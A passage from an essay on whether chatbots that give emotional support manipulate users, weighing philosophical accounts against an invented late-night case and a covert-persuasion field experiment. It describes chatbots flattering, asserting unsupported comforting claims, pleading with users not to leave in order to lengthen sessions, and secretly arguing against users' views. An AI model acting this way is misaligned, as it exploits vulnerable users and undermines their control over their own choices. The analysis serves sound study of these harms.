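# Emotional Support and Manipulation in AI Systems That Nobody Designed to Manipulate

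## Emotional support from chatbots and the question of manipulation

An emotionally responsive system is an AI system that detects a user's feelings, or is told about them by the user, and adapts its replies to them. Millions of people write to such systems when they are sad, anxious or lonely, and the replies comfort, encourage and advise them. Some replies also flatter or plead. If a friend wrote the same words to get something, most people would call it manipulation. It is less clear whether a chatbot's replies count as manipulation, because often nobody wrote the words or wanted the effect. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention, and lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules while that question remains unsettled.

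### Who turns to chatbots for support

Some emotionally responsive systems are companion apps, sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional company. These apps have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Others are general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people start using for tasks such as essays or work emails and later turn to for comfort. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that many users make this shift within a few days, some without meaning to.

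Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend on how a survey puts the question. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About half (49%) used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows that one in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University used a broader category that included social and personal uses, and found that 27% of US adults who use the internet used chatbots in these ways. Of those users, 39% had found a chatbot very or moderately helpful in talking about problems in a romantic or sexual relationship.

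*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that when the same centre asked chatbot users about bad experiences, 22% said they had felt manipulated. The true rate of manipulation could be higher or lower, because some users may feel manipulated by honest advice and others may never notice that a chatbot has misled them.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, compared the conversations of 766 people who had filled in a standard depression questionnaire. Those who scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about loneliness and relationship trouble, asked it for support more often, and used it markedly more late at night. Their conversations did not contain more suggestions to seek professional help than other participants' did.

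### How a language model comes to write what it writes

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that uses the conversation so far to compute which words are likely to come next, picks among them partly at random, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The same message can therefore get different replies. Programmers do not write these replies in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that these models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of a very large number of internal connections whenever the model's output misses its target.

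In the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous quantity of human writing to continue text as people do. That writing includes condolence letters and patient advice, but also guilt trips, sales pitches and lovers' quarrels. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that language models trained on internet text seem to pick up both persuasive and manipulative behavior.

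Developers then adjust the model further in a stage they call post-training. In one common method, people compare two replies to the same message, or users rate a reply as good or bad, and the adjustment makes the kind of reply they preferred more likely. Developers can also use behaviour as the measure, such as how long people keep talking. The term "training on user approval" covers both ratings and behaviour. A rating records that someone liked a reply but not why, so a comforting falsehood can be rated as highly as a comforting truth.

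A company also has more direct means. It can give the finished model instructions that apply to every conversation, or insert a fixed sentence that the model did not write.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually set manipulation apart from two other ways of influencing people. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons that she can assess for herself. Coercion, typically by a threat, leaves her no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which its editors published in a revised version in March 2026, introduces what lies between them with a story about two people. Tonya plans to do one thing, Y, and Irving wants her to do another, X. He has given her reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to force her. The entry lists ten tactics that he might try next. Four of them matter most for emotional support:

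- He makes Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y (a guilt trip).
- He puts her in an emotional state that makes X seem more fitting than it is.
- He makes her doubt her own judgment, so that she relies on his advice (gaslighting).
- He lets her know that if she does Y he will sulk or end the friendship (emotional blackmail).

Whether even these examples count as manipulation depends on the details. According to the entry, if Y is seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating Tonya when he makes her feel guilty about it.

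The middle ground between persuasion and coercion also includes much that hardly anyone would call manipulation. A candidate dresses up for an interview to make an impression, although the outfit is poor evidence of what the candidate is usually like. A health agency prints graphic pictures of diseased lungs for smokers who already know the facts. Most emotional support belongs here too. Someone who speaks gently to a grieving friend may change how the friend feels without offering an argument. A useful definition of manipulation has to be narrower than "any influence other than persuasion and coercion", because that would include all such comfort. The main proposals define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or stays hidden from her, as trickery, or as pressure.

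### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions about manipulation that people confuse in everyday talk. The identification question is which influences are manipulative and what they have in common. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. A person can answer the first without answering the second. She might consider a reply manipulative but justified, or consider it cruel but not manipulative, as with a plain insult.

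The definition of manipulation and the judgment of when it is wrong constrain each other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong. It follows that, coercion aside, rational persuasion is the only acceptable way to influence anyone. Few people would accept that conclusion, and anyone who rejects it must give up either the definition or the claim that manipulation is always wrong.

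Most philosophers give up the second. They doubt that manipulation is absolutely wrong, meaning wrong no matter what is at stake, because an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems to act rightly. A weaker claim is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh it. In another of the entry's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may well have done the right thing on balance, but an honest way of helping her would have been better, if there was one, because manipulating her was still pro tanto wrong. A third position is that manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it, which can fail completely. For example, a footballer who feints to the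 left misleads the defender but does nothing wrong.

Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the entry discusses, rejects even the presumption that manipulation is bad. His broad definition includes calming a person's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go smoothly, and he holds that manipulation in this sense is not typically bad. As he uses the word, calling a soothing reply manipulative is not a criticism. The entry replies that in ordinary conversation people usually do mean it as one. Anyone who adopts Cohen's neutral sense still has to explain why the bad cases are bad.

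There are several explanations of why manipulation is wrong. One appeals to harm, but harm can't fully explain it, because many people object to manipulation even when it benefits the target. Another is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her own life. Sarah Buss replies that manipulated people still make their own choices. A third explanation, which draws on Kant, is that manipulation treats a person as a device to operate. In Claudia Mills's version, the manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers". Which explanation is right matters more for a chatbot than for Irving, because a chatbot's reply can harm a user whatever produced it, but whether a language model can treat her as a device, in Mills's sense, depends on whether it has any attitude towards her.

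### Maya and the three replies

An invented case lets us compare the different accounts on the same facts. Maya's relationship ended two weeks ago. At 1 a.m. she writes to a general assistant, which she mostly uses for work, that she cannot sleep, has been rereading old messages, and wonders whether the break-up was her fault. A little later she writes good night. The assistant has no information about her ex beyond what she has typed.

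Replies A and B are two possible answers to Maya's first message. Reply A reads: "I'm sorry. Two weeks is not long, and it makes sense that this still hurts. What would you like to do now, talk about it or try to get some sleep?" Reply B reads: "Your ex never cared about you. You did nothing wrong." Nothing Maya has written supports either sentence in Reply B. Reply C is a response to her saying good night: "Please don't go. I'll be so lonely without you. Can't you stay a bit longer?"

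All three replies belong to the middle ground because they neither threaten her nor offer her an argument. Reply A influences her feelings just as B and C do, since it may calm her simply by acknowledging her grief. Reply B might let her sleep and keep her from sending a message she would regret, but it might also leave her with a false picture of the relationship. Reply C is about the assistant rather than the break-up, and it asks her to change a decision she has already made.

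Each reply could have come about in three ways.

| History | How the reply came about | Would it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | The company wrote the words, or told the model to produce words like them, in order to lengthen sessions. | Yes, until the company changes the script |
| Trained | Nobody wrote the words. Similar replies earned good ratings or kept people talking, and training made them more likely. | Yes, in similar conversations |
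| Chance | The model's partly random choice of words happened to produce them. Training had not favoured such replies for their effect on users. | Seldom |

In the chance history, the words still come from novels and private messages, where people often beg each other not to hang up, but their effect on users plays no part in why they appear on Maya's screen. Carroll and colleagues similarly distinguish a system that behaves manipulatively by accident from one whose behaviour forms a systematic pattern directed at an outcome. They expect a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice to arise from training incentives, so the trained history is more than a thought experiment.

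Each of the three replies has three possible histories, which makes nine cases. Maya cannot tell a reply's histories apart, because the words are the same in each. If manipulation is defined only by the words and their effect on her, all three histories of a reply must therefore be classified the same way, but they can be classified differently if the definition also includes why the words appeared. Reply A needs the same scrutiny as the others, because it ends in a question, and a company that wanted long sessions could script it that way to invite an answer.

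### Who the manipulator could be

If one of these replies does manipulate Maya, someone or something must be the manipulator. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, distinguishes technologies that people or firms use as tools from technologies that are themselves manipulators. A person and a firm stand in different positions towards Maya, so there are three candidates: a person, a firm and the chatbot itself.

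A person may use a chatbot as a tool to manipulate someone. Suppose a fraudster runs a chatbot under a false name to win Maya's affection and, later, her money. The fraudster chooses the target and the aim, and the chatbot writes the messages. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) compares an algorithm used this way to a hammer at a murder scene, where the intention belongs to the person who swung it.

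The company that built the assistant is another candidate for the manipulator, though it directs no single conversation. It chooses the training data, the ratings and the measure of a successful product. In the scripted history it also chose the words for their effect, but in the trained history it may have wanted only satisfied users. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that developers may intend the manipulation, or that it may result from an objective that poorly captures what they wanted, from personalisation that builds trust, or from a design meant to keep people engaged.

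When people complain that an algorithm manipulates them, they may loosely mean that its engineers or owners do. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) finds this reading too limited. Learning algorithms often work in ways their creators never intended, and in those cases no person behind the algorithm is doing the manipulating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever hold people's attention. It could settle on influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

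The difficulty with this third candidate is that the system may have no intentions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* proposes imputing an intention to it, based on the aims of the designer, the product or the user, or on effects that someone could have foreseen. A court might find that useful, but imputing an intention to the system does not show that it has one, so the proposal will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks manipulation requires a real intention.

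A conversation can have more than one possible manipulator, as when a fraudster uses a companion app that its makers have tuned for long sessions. Calling the system the manipulator also doesn't release its makers from responsibility. Carroll and colleagues attribute a kind of intent to AI systems, but they insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build, however unpredictably it behaves.

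## Manipulation as influence that bypasses reason or stays hidden

The bypassing account defines manipulation as influence that, unlike rational persuasion, goes around a person's own assessment of reasons. The hidden-influence account develops the same idea, since people can't assess an influence they don't notice. Both accounts explain much of what people resent about manipulation, but they have difficulty with comforting and pleading.

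### Going around a person's reasoning

The clearest examples of influence that bypasses reason are subliminal advertising, hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, as people popularly imagine them. Suppose a cinema flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice, and people get up and buy one without having had a chance to consider whether they wanted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this popular picture is almost certainly a wild exaggeration, but techniques that did work this way would clearly be manipulation. A companion app could attempt a mild form of conditioning by greeting a user with affection whenever she opens it in bed, until she reaches for it without deciding to. The philosopher Eric Cave also includes influence that works on unconscious motives, though he doesn't think all manipulation is of this kind.

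The account also suggests that manipulation is wrong because it leaves a person with less control over how she makes choices. Unlike a coercer, a manipulator leaves a person's options alone and, in Joseph Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

If "bypassing" reason means making no use of it, then defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason excludes almost all everyday manipulation, including all ten of Irving's tactics against Tonya. A guilt trip works because Tonya thinks about what she owes him, and nagging works because she weighs giving in against hearing the same request again tomorrow.

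A looser reading covers any influence that isn't itself a reason, even if the person goes on to deliberate. This includes guilt trips and nagging, but also much decent behaviour. Someone who invokes the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end, which may appeal more to feelings than to facts. People also accept most of what a trustworthy source tells them without consciously reasoning about it. All comfort would count too, because a kind tone is not an argument, so Reply A would manipulate Maya simply by soothing her.

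The account could allow that emotions can themselves be responses to reasons. Fear of a real danger is reasonable, and so is grief two weeks after a break-up. The sentence "it makes sense that this still hurts" in Reply A arguably gives Maya true information about her situation. But if some emotional appeals count as rational, the account needs a way to identify the ones that don't, which is close to the question it was meant to answer. The trickery account tries to answer it with a theory of faulty emotions.

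### Manipulating someone with good reasons

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulators often rely on their target's reasoning. He tests several meanings of the claim that manipulation must "bypass or subvert" a person's rational capacities. In his first case, Jones, a politician who doubts that God exists, quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. This doesn't bypass their reasoning, because his plan depends on their concluding that he is like them.

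Gorin also argues against defining manipulation as disrupting reasoning, as officials might do by frightening the public before proposing a security law. He gives the example of a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient wants a scarce treatment that the doctor has already decided not to give her. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, when he could have said that 90% do, and she decides against it. He manipulates her by exploiting a bias she already had, without disrupting her reasoning.

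Gorin argues that manipulation need not prevent a person's reasoning from doing its job, whether that job is to serve her own aims or to find out what she really has good reason to do. In a case he calls Trust Me, a man plans to tell an acquaintance an outrageous lie in two months' time. To earn her trust, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments in the meantime, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Her reasoning works perfectly throughout, and she makes good choices because of him. Gorin thinks that if she later read the man's journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her the whole time.

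A chatbot could take the man's place. A company could have its assistant give Maya excellent advice for two months so that she will later buy whatever it recommends, and no single message would bypass her reasoning. A defender of the bypassing account can reply that such advice only prepares for manipulation, as buying a crowbar prepares for a burglary. This reply has some force, because Gorin's conclusion rests on how readers react to the case. But the man never tells the lie, so the defender has to say that the acquaintance was not manipulated at all, which is hard to accept.

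Several later proposals keep the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason and drop the idea that it goes around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three of them:

- Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational influence that makes a person's deliberation worse.
- Gorin himself (2018) defines it as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.
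- Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that the manipulator exploits a person's ability to act on reasons in order to make her fall short, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

According to NUS Law's *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, Renzo first describes how a well-functioning autonomous person should ideally make decisions, then identifies manipulation as a distinctive interference with that process.

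These proposals handle comfort much better. If Maya is too upset to think clearly, a kind reply may help her deliberate better about whether to write to her ex. They also cover a guilt trip that makes someone give too much weight to another person's disappointment. But Hanna's formula doesn't fit one of Gorin's examples from 2014. A doctor frames the facts so that a severely depressed patient can make the choice that fits her own considered judgment, which her illness makes difficult. The framing improves her decision, but Gorin still calls it manipulation, though he thinks it isn't wrong even pro tanto.

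The encyclopedia raises the more general problem that these views have not settled which of several notions of reason matters. At 1 a.m. Maya's health gives her a reason to sleep, while her strongest wish may be for company. A reply that keeps her talking serves that wish but interferes with her sleep. Whether the reply is manipulative depends on which of the two counts.

### Hidden influence and hidden intentions

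The manipulators in Gorin's cases also keep something from their targets. Jones doesn't mention his doubts about God, the doctor doesn't explain why he chose that figure, and the man in Trust Me confides his plan only to his journal. Each would probably fail if his target knew what he was doing. Alan Ware proposed in 1981 that manipulation is influence the target does not know about or does not understand. The best-known version of this view is in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019).

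Their short definition is that "manipulation is hidden influence". In their full definition, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it, even if she tried to work out what was affecting her. Deception is therefore only one kind of manipulation. Someone who wants his partner to clean the house can lie that his mother is coming to visit, but he can also influence his partner's desires and emotions without creating a false belief.

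Susser and colleagues explain why concealment matters by comparing manipulation with persuasion and coercion, which both address a person openly. People are always under many influences but don't feel constantly manipulated, because they can usually notice an influence, allow for it and include it in their own explanation of why they acted. They can't do this with a hidden influence, and they feel "played" when they find out about it later. The same distinction applies to nudges, which steer people towards one option by changing how a choice is presented. A nutrition label openly helps people decide, while a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers, though Susser and colleagues add that the benefit may justify it.

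Other philosophers hold that manipulators hide their aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad (2019) holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. Iago influences Othello openly, in constant conversation, but Othello thinks Iago is his friend. Gregory Whitfield (2020) requires only that the method obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a teenager who nags for a new phone, since he hides nothing and couldn't plausibly deny what he wants.

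Klenk describes further cases in which nothing is hidden from the target. Janice plans to visit New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt, although the tactic is obvious. In another case, someone competing for a promotion offers drinks to a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, and makes no secret of why. In a third, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and what the advertisers want, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

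Susser and colleagues anticipate such cases. They suspect that usually someone tries to guilt or tempt another person covertly but fails to hide it, and so has attempted manipulation without succeeding. This fits a clumsy salesman but not Janice's father, who may not care whether she sees through him, and whose tactic works anyway.

Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence account, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she notices, although he did exactly what he does to every other customer. Whether he is a manipulator would depend on how alert she was, or on luck. Defenders could avoid this by defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. Klenk replies that Susser and colleagues reserve the word for successful cases, and the change would still leave out people who never try to hide anything.

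### What a chatbot might hide

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that defining manipulation as hidden influence is of little use for AI until someone specifies what has to be hidden. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence came about. The last option would make any unlabelled influence from an AI system manipulative, however harmless.

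A chatbot might conceal that it is a machine. The fraudster who runs one under a false name is plainly deceiving people. Maya's assistant doesn't hide that it is a machine, and she has used it for work for months.

A chatbot might also conceal that it has no feelings behind its warmth. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) divides empathy into a cognitive part (understanding what someone feels), an emotional part (feeling something similar) and a motivational part. Judging by its replies, a chatbot can do well at the first without having the others. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) observes that faking emotion can count as manipulative among people, and the theorist Sherry Turkle strongly opposes machines that put up an emotional façade. Others argue that simulated empathy could have an advantage because human empathy is selective and biased, but this doesn't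 settle whether simulated empathy misleads anyone.

Whether a chatbot's apparent empathy misleads users depends partly on what they believe about it. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users who had all perceived empathy from a chatbot. Most thought that emotional resonance and caring were essential to human empathy and missing from AI empathy. They still told chatbots more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because the replies were helpful and showed a detailed understanding of their situation. Cao and colleagues mention an argument that systems which appear to care but do not may be deceptive. That argument seems too simple for most of these users, since the warmth influenced them even though they didn't believe the chatbot cared. Twenty-one interviews can't show how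 common their attitude is, and people who form romantic attachments to companion apps may see things differently.

The wording matters too. "I'm sorry" in Reply A is a conventional way to acknowledge bad news, and people say it to strangers without claiming to share their grief. Reply C uses a future feeling, "I'll be so lonely without you", as a reason for Maya to stay. If the assistant won't feel lonely, that reason is false. Even if Maya knows this during the day, it might still influence her at 1 a.m.

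The company's commercial aim could also stay hidden. Maya presumably knows that the company wants to make money, but not that it chose a particular sentence to keep her online. Belohrad's and Whitfield's views fit the scripted history of Reply C very well, because the plea looks like attachment, its purpose is to prolong the session, and the company can always say that the assistant was only being friendly.

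In the trained history, Maya can't tell from the conversation that training favoured such pleas, and the company may not know it either. Under Susser and colleagues' full definition, this isn't manipulation, because nobody is intentionally hiding anything. Whether manipulation requires intention is a separate dispute, but if the definition dropped the word "intentionally", concealment would no longer separate good replies from bad ones. Training on user approval may have shaped the kind words in Reply A as much as the plea in Reply C, and Maya can't see its effect in either. The definition would then have to distinguish the replies solely by its other condition, that the influence exploits a weakness.

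### What disclosure can cure

If concealment makes influence manipulative, disclosure should stop it from being manipulative. Some laws already require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. If a user thinks she has met a man called Daniel, this corrects a belief that the rest of her understanding depends on, but it won't necessarily make her harder to influence.

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point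 in trying to change it. Experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also found people more open to opposing arguments when they thought an AI was the source. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labeling a message as written by an AI or a human expert did not change how persuasive it was, although most participants believed the label. The results differ on whether identifying the source as an AI increases its influence or leaves it unchanged, but none of the studies found that it reduced the AI's influence. They all concern opinions, so the findings may not apply to loneliness.

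A specific disclosure would help Maya more than a general line in the terms of service such as "we earn money when you use this product". If a note under Reply C read "We added this message because it keeps people online longer", she could treat the plea as she treats an advert. But the company could only write that note in the scripted history, where someone knows the message's purpose. In the trained history, it would first have to find out which habits the model had picked up and why.

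Full disclosure has no effect on manipulation that was open from the start. Klenk gives the example of a "roach motel", a service that is easy to join but so tedious to cancel that people give up, even though they understand exactly what is happening to them.

He also has a moral objection to treating disclosure as the remedy. If manipulation ends as soon as the target notices it, then a target who could have noticed it seems partly at fault. Policy would then tend to focus on teaching the public to spot tricks, which is often politically easier than restraining the people who use them. This would work badly for emotional support. Someone writing to a chatbot late at night because she can't sleep is poorly placed to check its messages for manipulation, while the company has the time, staff and data to do it. Disclosure is still useful because it removes false beliefs and gives critics something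 to check, but it can't be the whole remedy.

### An experiment with covert persuasion

A large field experiment tested how powerful hidden influence is in ordinary chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a secret instruction to argue against each person's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

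Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The 95% confidence interval for the covert persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its effect on the vote could be zero.

This comparison doesn't show that hiding an influence makes it weak, because the two treatments differed in much besides concealment. The covert assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the subject did come up, the sentences that named it ran to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open treatment.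 Length probably matters a good deal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat expert human persuaders largely because it supplied more information faster, and a passing remark can't include much information.

Rarity alone doesn't explain the gap either. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument moved the people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open effect. The effect was also no larger among people whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings. A side test suggests that sustained attention to the subject makes a difference. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed to present it favourably to some people and evenly to others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half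 of that effect remained three weeks later.

The experiment also shows that "hidden" is hard to define. Participants could read the arguments for or against basic income, and only the instruction behind them was secret, so the experiment tested hidden intent more than unnoticed influence. The intent was not fully hidden either, since people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as everyone else did.

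The main limit on covert persuasion in the study was that people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy. Maya, however, raises the break-up herself, and every sentence of the reply is about it. A company that wants longer sessions could try to prolong one each time a user says good night. The researchers were trying to change policy opinions, not to comfort users or make it harder for them to leave, so their 1-point effect does not estimate what a hidden aim could do in Maya's conversation. A small effect would not refute the hidden-influence account either, because Susser and colleagues object mainly to what covert influence does to a person's control over her decisions, and a weak influence can still be covert.

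### Verdicts on Maya's replies

The table gives the verdicts for the scripted history, where the accounts have most to say.

| Account | Reply A (comfort and a question) | Reply B ("Your ex never cared") | Reply C ("Please don't go") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing, read strictly | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Bypassing, read loosely | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
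| Interference with reasons | Probably not for Hanna and Renzo, possibly for Gorin | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Hidden influence | Doubtful, since she can see how it comforts her | Manipulation, if she takes it as informed | Depends on whether she sees through it |
| Hidden intent | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

The same dilemma arises here, because neither reading of "bypassing" distinguishes between the replies. The views on interference distinguish them better. Reply B gives Maya an unsupported premise for deciding whether to contact her ex, and Reply C gives her a doubtful reason not to go to sleep. Reply A leaves both options open, so it doesn't seem to make her deliberation worse. Gorin might still object to Reply A, because the company chose the words for their effect on session length and not for any reason Maya has.

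Reply A looks worst on Belohrad's hidden-intent view, because it reads as concern for Maya while the company wanted her to keep typing. That judgment seems right if the closing question is bait, but a company can want to help people and also hope that they come back, as a good café does. Belohrad's view needs a way to handle such mixed motives before we can apply it to ordinary commercial kindness.

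The two readings of "bypassing" give the same results in the trained and chance histories as before, because they concern only how the words work on Maya. The other three rows change, since Hanna, Gorin, Renzo, and Susser and colleagues all include intention or deliberateness in their definitions, and hidden intent requires an intent. If nobody chose the words for their effect, none of the replies is manipulation on these views, unless the system itself can have the relevant aim.

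Reply C is the hardest case for the hidden-influence account, even when the company wrote it. Maya can read the plea, knows what she is being asked to do, and may be sure that nobody will be lonely when she closes the app. If she stays another half hour anyway because leaving feels unkind, the account implies that she wasn't manipulated, just as it implies that Janice wasn't.

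## Manipulation as causing unwarranted beliefs and feelings

On the trickery account, manipulation leads a person into faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. Lying is one example, because a liar gets someone to believe something false. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on the state of mind it produces, not on whether the person notices the influence or reasons about it. A reply could therefore manipulate Maya even if she understands exactly how it affects her, because it could still leave her with a feeling that her situation doesn't warrant.

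### Standards for beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle set out the account in 1996. He pictured a manipulator "adjusting her psychological levers", with one lever each for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting, and the manipulator tries to move it away from there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describe the ideals he had in mind:

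- A belief should be true.
- Attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand.
- A desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do.
- An emotion should be appropriate to the situation and make its important features stand out.

Claudia Mills gave a narrower version in 1995, in which a manipulator presents reasons as good while knowing they are bad. Barnhill's counterexample is a homeowner who bakes cookies before showing the house to buyers. The smell makes them like the house, but nobody has offered it as a reason to buy. Noggle's version counts this as manipulation, because a pleasant smell on the day of a visit is a poor motive for buying a house. A bakery that puts fresh cookies in its window isn't manipulating anyone, since the smell is a good motive for buying cookies.

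Barnhill's own 2014 definition adds that the person must fall short in a way that typically isn't in their own self-interest, or probably isn't in the present case. She also excludes plain lies and intimidation, though she admits that these exclusions may look ad hoc. A chatbot's outright lie would therefore be manipulation under Noggle's definition but not under Barnhill's.

### When an emotion fits

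An emotion fits a situation that has the feature the emotion responds to. Fear fits danger, guilt fits having done wrong, and grief fits a loss. The strength of the emotion matters too, so terror doesn't fit a tiny risk. Fit doesn't depend on whether a feeling is pleasant or useful. Maya's grief is painful and keeps her awake, but it fits because she has lost someone. Relief at good news doesn't fit if the news is false, even though the relief is pleasant.

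Barnhill shows what difference this makes with two cases about guilt. In her version of Janice's cancelled trip, the father makes Janice feel guilty about worrying her parents, although his real objection is the cost. In the other case, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father tells her all weekend that this was wrong, and she feels guilty and returns the money. He persistently tries to make her feel guilty in both cases, but he manipulates her only in the first, where the guilt is excessive. Barnhill explains arguments about sad films in the same way. People who call a film manipulative think it makes viewers sadder than its events warrant.

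Noggle concludes that non-rational influence can be entirely proper. For example, it isn't manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling".

This makes the trickery account well suited to emotional support. Reply A acknowledges grief that fits Maya's situation and asks what she wants to do, so it can be legitimate without giving an argument. Other comforting replies fail the test. If a user writes that her partner has threatened her, a reply that calms her by calling it an ordinary quarrel removes a fear that fits her situation. Telling Maya that two weeks is plenty of time to get over someone would do the same to her grief.

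A reply can make Maya's grief easier to bear without persuading her that she has lost little, so easing her grief need not move her away from the ideal, even if grief fits. A reply can also turn her attention from old messages to sleep, which matters more at 1 a.m.

### Giving in as a mistake

Some familiar tactics don't seem to produce any faulty state of mind. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has made. Carola may see the situation accurately, and her alarm may be warranted. Reply C can also keep Maya awake without giving her a false belief.

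Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) revises the theory to include such cases. It defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, or it can be weakness of will (akrasia), which means choosing against one's own judgment of what is best. On this view, manipulative pressure works when and because the target chooses akratically. Maya judges that she should sleep, and Reply C gets her to act against that judgment.

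The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works through weak will. A parent whose teenager has nagged for weeks may decide that a month of peace is worth the price of a phone. The parent acts on a sensible judgment and makes no obvious mistake, but the nagging still looks manipulative. Noggle could deny that it is manipulative, but nagging is one of the examples his revision was meant to cover.

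Cohen also doubts that any definition can succeed. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear cases. A metaphor holds the cluster together, that of operating a person like a mechanism. Several features make the metaphor apt, and none of them is essential:

- an intention to influence the person in this way
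- getting into her head
- exploiting her vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- effects that she doesn't want
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation

The scripted Reply C has most of these features. The trained version lacks the intention but keeps much of the rest, so it counts as less manipulative but not innocent, which seems a sensible verdict on Maya's case. Oddly, though, the feature about expectations implies that the same plea would become less manipulative if pleading became normal in companion apps, even if it kept just as many people awake.

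### Whose standard counts

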